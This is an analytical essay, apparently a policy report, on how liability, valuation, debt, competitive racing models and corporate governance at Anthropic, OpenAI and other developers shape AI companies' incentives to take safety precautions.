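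Suppose a developer worth $150 billion has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $5 billion would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the company cannot lose more than the $150 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1.5 billion. The company will refuse the safeguard even if it is certain that a court would hold it liable.

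In general, if a company spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*) and the harm would be *L*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

A company whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*.

The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes, and Shavell showed that below some level it takes none.

Whether a company buys the safeguard also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the $5 billion safeguard cut the risk to 0.2 per cent instead of zero, it would still be worth buying, because it would prevent $8 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, a company would need to be worth at least $625 billion before it bought the safeguard. Under a negligence rule that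 required the safeguard, $500 billion would be enough, because buying it would free the company from liability altogether.

Whether developers are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) depends on the size of the accident. In 2025 Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and concluded that it would not bankrupt Google or Meta but could plausibly bankrupt several start-ups. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. It now has about $250 billion in cash, and a $20 billion liability would take 8 per cent of that. Even in 2025, Trout doubted that being judgment-proof was the industry's main problem, and suspected that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in reserve for accidents.

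### How a larger stake can make a company more careful

The main objection to the fourth premise follows from the same arithmetic. If the developer is worth $1,500 billion, it can pay for all $1,000 billion of harm. Its expected loss is then $10 billion, the same as society's, so it buys the safeguard.

| Company's value | Most it would have to pay | Expected loss | Buys the $5bn safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
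| $150bn | $150bn | $1.5bn | No |
| $500bn | $500bn | $5bn | Indifferent |
| $1,500bn | $1,000bn | $10bn | Yes |

Shavell (2005) states the general result that people whose assets cover the harm they might do have the right incentives, while people with fewer assets take too little care. In the example, the small company would pay up to $1.5 billion to remove one percentage point of risk, and the large one up to $10 billion. Large bills can make a delay more expensive, but having more to lose makes a company more careful.

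"Financial stakes" can therefore mean what a company owes or what its owners would lose if it failed, and the two have opposite effects on safety choices. If a company had assets of $1,500 billion but owed $1,400 billion, its owners would have only $100 billion to lose, so they would value the safeguard at $1 billion and refuse it.

Most of Anthropic's value is expected future profit, and a catastrophe could destroy much of it before any victim got paid. That would be bad for the victims, but it would deter the owners as strongly as paying compensation would, because they lose the money either way. They could even lose more than the harm they caused. If the accident wiped out the entire $1,500 billion company, its owners' expected loss would be $15 billion, and they would pay more for the safeguard than the $10 billion it is worth to everyone else.

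This works only if caution doesn't itself threaten the company. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail either because it owes damages or because its profits are poor. The company may take more care than is efficient if damages are the main threat, but if poor profits are, it takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take.

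A company short of cash can have a financial reason to reject a safeguard, even if its valuation is high. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous accident, but delays a model and adds two percentage points to the chance of running out of money. For a company worth $1,500 billion, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $15 billion but creates one of $30 billion, so the owners would refuse it. If the company were worth twice as much, both figures would double and the owners would still refuse. A high valuation should therefore encourage more caution at Anthropic, which can easily pay for a delay, than at OpenAI, which needs new money. Trout thinks that for many AI start-ups, falling behind competitors is a more pressing threat to survival than a rare and enormous legal bill.

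### What banks did when they had less to lose

Economists have studied a similar idea in banking for decades. A bank's charter value, also called franchise value, is the present value of its expected future profits, which its owners lose if it fails.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used charter value to explain why serious trouble began in American banking in the early 1980s, after deposit insurance had seemed to work well for most of fifty years. The insurance had always rewarded risk-taking, because every bank paid the same rate however much risk it took. Keeley hypothesized that banks had held back while they had valuable businesses to protect, and that growing competition then reduced that value. Keeley (1988), a working paper with the same title, tested this hypothesis on 85 large bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986.

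Later research supports part of this. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, followed more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. Those with higher charter value had steadier share prices, more capital and less risky assets, after allowing for their size and the growth of the local economy. They were about as likely as other banks to make risky loans, but they spread their lending more widely. The study can't fully establish that higher charter value led to lower risk, since investors may also pay less for a bank they know is taking risks.

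American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, lost much of their capital and charter value in the late 1970s and 1980s. According to Demsetz and colleagues, many owners then used insured deposits to buy high-risk bonds and commercial property, and taxpayers eventually paid for the rescue. The same three economists also argued, in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (1997), that managers' own dislike of risk can offset the owners' appetite for it.

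The financial crisis of 2008 fits the theory less well, because some very profitable companies took enormous risks. The Swiss bank UBS had earned stable returns of more than 30 per cent on the capital in its wealth management business, yet it lost over $50 billion in 2008. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019) explain in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* that a valuable business makes its owners more careful with a gamble of a given size, but also lets them borrow more and gamble on a larger scale.

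The second effect can outweigh the first, as an invented example shows. A bank can borrow money for a side bet that earns 10 per cent nine times in ten. Otherwise the bank loses all the borrowed money and the profit from its main business. On average, the bet loses 1 per cent of the money borrowed. A bank with a main profit of 10 can borrow only 10. With the bet, its owners would get 0.9 × (10 + 1), or 9.9, on average, which is less than 10, so they decline. A bank with a main profit of 20 can borrow 30. Its owners would get 0.9 × (20 + 3), or 20.7, on average, which is more than 20, so they accept, although they have twice as much to lose.

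AI developers can grow in a similar way. When Anthropic was worth $60 billion, suppliers would hardly have accepted commitments from it on today's scale. A high valuation may make a developer test each model more carefully, but it may also help the developer fund larger models, more of them, and faster research. Total risk could therefore rise even if the developer became more careful.

A bank's gamble costs its depositors or their insurer money only if the bank fails, so owners who protect the bank protect them too. An AI developer, however, can harm a great many people and remain profitable. The banking research therefore applies mainly to accidents that would badly damage the developer itself.

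### Harm that a high valuation does not deter

Even the $1,500 billion company in the example would buy the safeguard only if it expected to pay for the harm. If victims could trace the harm to the company only one time in three, its expected bill would fall from $10 billion to $3.3 billion, and it would refuse to spend $5 billion on the safeguard. The chance of being traced would have to be at least one half for the company to buy it. For many scams the chance is probably much lower, since the victim may not know that the scammer used AI, or whose AI it was. Trout adds that courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for many of the harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it would be so hard to show which agent caused them.

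Some harm would also exceed the value of any company. A 1 per cent chance of $10,000 billion of harm has an expected cost of $100 billion, but the owners of a $1,500 billion company would lose at most $15 billion in expectation. They would refuse to pay $20 billion for a safeguard that prevented the full $100 billion of expected harm. For a catastrophe of that size, the most valuable AI developers are judgment-proof, like Shavell's electricity company.

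Human extinction, or the collapse of government, would leave no court to sue in. The owners would still have a strong personal reason to avoid it, since they would lose their company and perhaps their lives. But each owner bears only a tiny part of a loss that falls on more than eight billion people, and weighs that part against profits that few others share. Liability could still help indirectly. Trout argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also lower the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have the same causes.

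### Whether suppliers and lenders restrain developers

Lenders have reason to dislike gambles, because they earn a fixed rate of interest however well a developer does and can lose most of their money if it fails. If the developer can easily pay its bills, they should prefer longer testing to even a small chance of ruin, but if it needs new revenue to make its next payment, they may want the model released soon. Either way, lenders have no financial reason to care about harm that leaves the developer able to pay.

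Guarantees weaken even this restraint. In the deal that pays for Google's chips, Broadcom protects the senior lenders against most losses. These lenders are much like insured bank depositors, who, as Demsetz and colleagues point out, have little reason to monitor a bank's risks. Broadcom, which takes on most of the risk, also profits from putting more chips into service. The unprotected investors charge more interest, but their rate is fixed in advance, so it does not rise if a developer later shortens a test.

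Suppliers that own shares in an AI developer have more to lose from an accident. Amazon's holding in Anthropic is worth $238.7 billion, so a 1 per cent chance of an accident that wiped out the company would cost Amazon an expected $2.4 billion or so. A three-month delay that cost Anthropic $1.7 billion of revenue would cost Amazon much less, because Amazon owns only part of the company and Anthropic owes it the same minimum payments either way. If the delay removed that risk, Amazon should want Anthropic to wait. A supplier without a large stake has less reason to worry about such an accident, because it could probably find another customer for its chips while compute is as scarce as it was in late 2026.

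Suppliers can also push a developer to grow, since Google's and Amazon's funding for Anthropic reportedly comes with conditions that reward growth. Even suppliers that want more caution have few ways to get it, because their shares carry no votes. A lender could in principle require a minimum period of testing, but few lenders are equipped to judge whether the tests are any good. Lenders have the most influence when a developer needs more money, which is also when delay would hurt the developer most.

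## Competition for the lead as a separate cause of risk-taking

A developer with no debts or compute contracts can still have a reason to hurry, because a competitor may get ahead. In a race, arriving first brings a large prize, and each competitor's speed affects the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races separately from corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit.

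Suppose a debt-free company has no competitors in a market worth $200 billion. Another month of testing would cost it $1.5 billion in sales and remove a 1 per cent chance that its model causes an accident that ends the whole industry. Removing that chance is worth $2 billion to the company, so it runs the extra tests.

Now suppose two such companies share the market. Each expects $75 billion of profit in any case and has an even chance of another $50 billion, which goes to whichever takes the lead, so each is worth $100 billion. A month of testing costs a company $0.75 billion in sales and lowers its chance of leading by one percentage point, which costs another $0.5 billion. The test is now worth only $1 billion to the company, because the other half of the benefit goes to its rival. That is less than the total cost of $1.25 billion, so the company skips the test, and its rival does the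 same. If both tested, neither's chance of leading would fall, and each would give up $0.75 billion in sales for a benefit of $2 billion.

Because of competition, the company will now pay at most $1 billion to remove a percentage point of risk, half of what it would pay otherwise. Competition also raises the cost of a month's delay by two-thirds. Neither effect alone would make the company skip the test in this example. Neither company has any debt, so debt relief could not make the company wait, but an enforceable agreement between the two could.

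### Safety, ability and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a simple model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

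A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. For companies, it can stand for how much more valuable winning is than losing.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

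*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. It also falls when losing is worse, and rises when ability counts for more than shortcuts.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
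|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' abilities raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have a chance of winning. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead allows. If its ability is 0.2 above the next team's, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance that it causes a disaster.

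More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than shortcuts. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When *μ*, the importance of ability relative to shortcuts, is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest

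In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the danger comes from the competition itself. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5 per cent of its compute into safety research, chooses a fixed share for research that makes models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developers choose. Quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace, but AI itself speeds up research tenfold by the end of the period.

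Running a model of a given capability adds some risk every month, and training a more capable one adds risk with each advance. A year of safety research cuts both risks by 64 per cent at every later stage. A slower developer therefore spends more months exposed to danger but knows more about safety at each stage. A catastrophe at any one of the three developers destroys the value of all three.

If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. A developer that finishes a year before two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three finish together.

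Gan then asks how much a month's delay must lower the hazard, which for small risks is roughly the chance of catastrophe, before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three developers, one of them still wins the prize, so the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25 per cent a month. A racing developer that waits also gives up some of its chance of the prize, worth 2.5 per cent of its expected value, so a month costs it 2.75 per cent. Its caution protects all three developers, so it counts only a third of the benefit and waits only if the month lowers the hazard by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

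In general, the hazard reduction that a racing developer demands is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the strength of the advantage from a head start and *π* the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's numbers, 0.25 percentage points of the total come from discounting, 0.5 from the shared hazard and 7.5 from the contest.

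The table shows what happens when Gan removes one cause at a time. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, shared hazard remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
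| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent, if Gan does it first, but only 27, or 39 per cent, if Gan first makes developers count the whole hazard. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because each cause multiplies the effect of the other. A developer that counts only a third of the benefit of caution in effect triples the weight it gives to everything it gains from speed, including its chance of the prize.

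### What Gan assumed

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the size of the prize, the discount rate and the safety share.

The most important assumption is that racing developers put half their compute into capability research. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the contest accounts for all the speed that discounting and the shared hazard do not. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce a race like this, but nobody has measured its actual strength.

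Gan also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race, so the model omits one reason to slow down, which is that moving chips out of research brings extra sales. Few people would expect an industry to do almost no capability research for nearly six years. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 per cent. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the difference if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, or 44 per cent on average. When a delay prevents less harm, weaker incentives are enough to keep developers from choosing it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, discounting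 and the shared hazard alone would push developers beyond the assumed half of their compute.

### Why one careful developer achieves little

If one of Gan's developers cut its research to the common-rule level, its two rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three to the rule. Most of that fall comes from the developer's own cut, since Gan's formulas would put the risk at 61 per cent if its rivals did not react.

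When one developer holds back, its rivals might even speed up. If one of three developers holds back slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times one developer's business, and speed up if it is worth less. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more optimistic result from a model by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and two economists, in which a company that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too.

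More spending on safety does not end the race in Gan's model, and neither would an agreement that does not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the racers would also raise their research share to 75 per cent, which is all that would remain. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if they spent the same share on safety under a common rule.

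If all developers published every advance immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, publication is delayed, companies keep some findings to themselves, and foreign competitors can read what others publish.

### What changes when competitors can respond

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep to it, so none can reward a rival for slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

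An invented example shows when two AI companies race. At full speed, each company's own progress raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent. Safety research can keep up with half of full speed. If both companies slow to half speed, each gives up 5 percentage points of profit growth a year, but a company that slows alone gives up 10. Suppose also that the danger is constant once AI is ahead of safety research.

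| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | What companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race |
| 5% to 10% | They race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | They can slow down together, and racing whatever happens no longer pays |

The middle row matters most for policy, because both companies would prefer to slow down but may still race. Two chief executives have described being in a similar position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei as saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, stopping is permanent, and companies can keep going until disaster strikes if they are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped or strongly doubt that it ever would.

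Secrecy makes slowing down harder in both papers. Suppose a company secretly works at full speed for six months while its rival keeps to half speed. When the rival notices, the company has a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but their teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's ability only to judge how much safety they must give up. When companies can respond to each other, they can use the same information to check that a rival is holding back.

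Researchers agree less about how the number of competitors affects risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 with three and 81 with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more companies make the race more dangerous, because the industry spends more of its resources on speed and less on safety. But *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), which uses a different model, concludes that the danger comes from having a second competitor, and that adding more makes companies less reckless. The argument that rivalry reduces care is therefore better supported than any claim about the ideal number of companies.

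All these models also assume that a catastrophe ruins the developers, so they do not cover harm that falls only on outsiders.

### Whether falling behind makes a competitor less careful

A race can affect competitors differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the weakest teams take the least care when each team knows only its own ability. When all abilities are public, the leader takes more care the larger its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the company in front may pause until the one behind catches up, and then both go slowly. But if AI is too far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing.

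Competition may not make every company careless. A company with a large lead can test for longer without falling behind, and even if its lead is shrinking, it may still prefer a slower race that both companies survive. A close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, at least until the company behind starts taking risks to catch up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a contest. The researchers paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player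 who had gone furthest won £2.

Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For someone who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's choice depended most clearly on what the other player had just done. An unsafe move by the other player multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about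 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to around 57 per cent. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe, those behind were estimated to be somewhat less likely to repeat it.

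The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. To test that, the researchers would need a group of players who developed the same technology without a rival. They also can't be sure that a rival's unsafe move causes an unsafe reply, since each move depends on everything both players did before.

The results only suggest how companies might behave. The players risked a few pounds of their own winnings, and nobody outside the game could get hurt. They also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas an AI developer seldom knows how thoroughly a competitor has tested a model. The most plausible lesson is that when one company visibly takes a shortcut, others may be encouraged to do the same. Among real developers, it would also be hard to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being short of money, because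 investors are less willing to fund a company that is falling behind.

### When safety helps, and when the prize disappoints

In most race models, safety only slows a developer down. In a LessWrong discussion called *AI arms race*, a reader of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues replied that teams may have to make AI safe in some respects for it to work well. This is true of safety that customers notice and pay for, but not of precautions such as checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

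Better safety research can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, if the same effort produced 25 per cent more safety knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed. But developers would raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent and about a quarter of the benefit would be lost.

Developers may also overestimate what they would gain by winning the race. *Against racing to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum mainly about countries, argues that racing is in nobody's interest because cooperation offers most of the same benefits with much less risk. Customers may also switch to a later company with a better or cheaper model. But developers act on the gain they expect, so overestimating it can still make them race until they change their minds.

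Even developers who agree that the prize isn't worth the danger may keep racing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this happens once there are enough companies. Suppose a safe win is worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost each of two companies $150 billion, whether or not it joined the race. The chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent if only one company develops the technology and 55 per cent if both do.

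| | Expected result for the company |
|---|---|
| Both stay out | $0 |
| It stays out while its rival goes ahead | −$75bn |
| Both go ahead, each with an even chance of winning | −$60bn |

If a company's rival is going ahead, the company loses $15 billion less by joining in than by holding back. Both then expect to lose $60 billion, although they could have avoided any loss. Executives can therefore sincerely warn about AI and ask for rules that bind everyone, while still spending heavily on the race.

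### How capital and racing feed each other

Rivalry and capital commitments are separate causes of haste, but each can strengthen the other. Investors will put more money into a company that might earn larger profits by winning, and the company can spend that money on chips to speed up development. Its competitors then need more chips to keep up, so they raise money and sign contracts of their own.

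The size of the prize makes a large difference in Gan's model. In the table, only the prize changes, and the strength of the contest stays fixed.

| Prize compared with one developer's business | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 49% |
| Three times as large | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 95%, the most the model allows | 81% |

A promising prize could therefore lead developers to make large commitments and to be less careful, even if the commitments themselves had no effect on their care. Outsiders would see the companies with the largest contracts taking the most risks, and might blame the contracts. But a developer that cancelled its contracts would still face the same rivals and the same prize.

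Capital can still speed up the race by paying for more chips. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. Extra resources can make AI safer when there are few companies, because each can put more into safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A fall in investment would slow AI development in the model, but with only a few developers it could also leave less for safety.

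Contracts that charge for unused capacity make delays more expensive, but they also make it cheaper to speed up in response to a rival's advance, because a developer can use chips that customers do not need at almost no extra cost.

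## Who decides inside a company, and what they personally stand to gain

In the race models, each developer is a single decision-maker. In practice, individuals within the company decide when an AI model is ready, and their shares of the profit from an early release and the loss from an accident differ widely.

| Who | Gains from an early release | Loses in a serious accident | Power over a release |
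|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | A higher value for very large shareholdings | Much of their wealth, and their reputation | Usually run the company |
| Staff with shares | A higher value for what may be most of their savings | Savings and perhaps a job | Can object, refuse or leave |
| Outside investors | Profit on one holding among many | The money they invested | Can refuse new money, but often have few votes |
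| Suppliers with shares | Share value and more sales of computing | Share value and a customer | Contract terms, usually no votes |
| Directors | Fees, and often shares | Reputation, and possibly a lawsuit | Can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive |

Nearly everyone in the table would lose money if an accident ruined the company. Large investment funds might prefer more caution than the founders do, because the funds also own the banks and hospitals that an AI-assisted cyberattack would hit.

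Google owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic but also sells a competing model, Gemini. If a delay cost Anthropic's shareholders $1 billion, Google would lose $134 million on its shares but might win some of the customers who didn't want to wait. Suppliers influence Anthropic mainly through conditions on their financing. The listing reduced that influence because Google and the chipmaker AMD paid $12.5 billion for shares up front, replacing money that Anthropic could otherwise have drawn only by meeting conditions. Zinner (2026) adds in *Anthropic After the IPO* that suppliers' contract rights don't prove that they have used those rights to pressure the company.

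### What Anthropic's founders own and have pledged

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, each founder's holding was worth $21.3 billion, and the fifth left after the pledge would be worth $4.3 billion.

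The pledge cuts a founder's financial gain from haste and loss from an accident by the same proportion, which leaves the balance between them unchanged but gives other motives more weight. Suppose a delay would lower the share price by 0.1 per cent and remove a 0.05 per cent chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless. Suppose also that the founder would pay $5 million to remove that chance for reasons unrelated to the shares, such as concern for the victims.

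| | Cost of delay to the founder | Expected loss on shares avoided | Value of other reasons | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares | $21.3m | $10.7m | $5m | Release now |
| Keeps a fifth | $4.3m | $2.1m | $5m | Delay |

Pledging to donate their wealth weakens founders' financial incentives only if they care less about money they give away than about money they keep. A founder who expects the donations to save many lives may want a high share price just as much as before. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $75 billion, into its own Public Benefit Fund, so its charitable plans depend on the share price too.

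### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders together own roughly a tenth of the company but control most shareholder votes. According to its prospectus, the company divides money and votes among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | Yes | 49.9 per cent on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
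| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | No | 50.1 per cent on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders choose them. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their share of the vote follows how Class A holders vote. The founders lose that share once the company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

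The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust gained its majority on the board only recently. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that in 2023 the trust could choose one director out of five, with more to follow. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates the majority to April 2026. One of the trust's directors resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the seat was still empty in October. The vacancy left the board evenly split, with three directors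 chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break most ties.

The trustees can't hold back a model themselves; they would have to persuade or replace directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The board has a safety and risk committee, and the trust chose both of its members. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule giving the board the decision on whether to release a dangerous model.

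Other people can also change the trust's powers. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026), and the newsletter AI Lab Watch had earlier warned that such a power might make the trust ineffective. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. This protects the trust from outside investors but leaves it subject to people who hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares. How well the trust works therefore depends on whether employees would side with the trustees in a dispute that lowered the share price.

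### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and removes all the company's directors, and Stokel-Walker puts its stake at 26 per cent.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, set conditions for allowing the change. The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. At least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, is not on that board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026,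 attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

These powers are more explicit than those of Anthropic's trust. But they take effect only if the committee steps in, because OpenAI's rules leave the ordinary decision to release a model to Sam Altman or someone he designates. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

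If a delayed model cut OpenAI's valuation from $1.25 trillion to $1 trillion, as in the earlier example, the foundation would have $65 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors would not personally receive any of that money, but they could come to see a delay as taking money from good causes. Anthropic's trust has no such financial stake.

OpenAI's need for money could also weaken the rules it has agreed to. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public. That month, a critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a good price.

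### Developers inside Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The large technology companies have no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has special voting shares in SpaceX, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Google's two founders hold just over half the votes at Alphabet. Google DeepMind sought more independence from its parent, but Google ended the talks in 2021. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

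Shareholders in these companies could not stop a careful founder from postponing a model for a year, but a founder who was careless would also face little formal resistance. A month's delay to one model hardly affects the value of Alphabet, so its owners can be patient, but people who run an AI division may still depend on its success for their bonuses and standing.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

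OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three of the four directors who made the decision owned no shares in the company, and no shareholder had the votes to overrule them. Yet four days later Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Those with large financial stakes had pushed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

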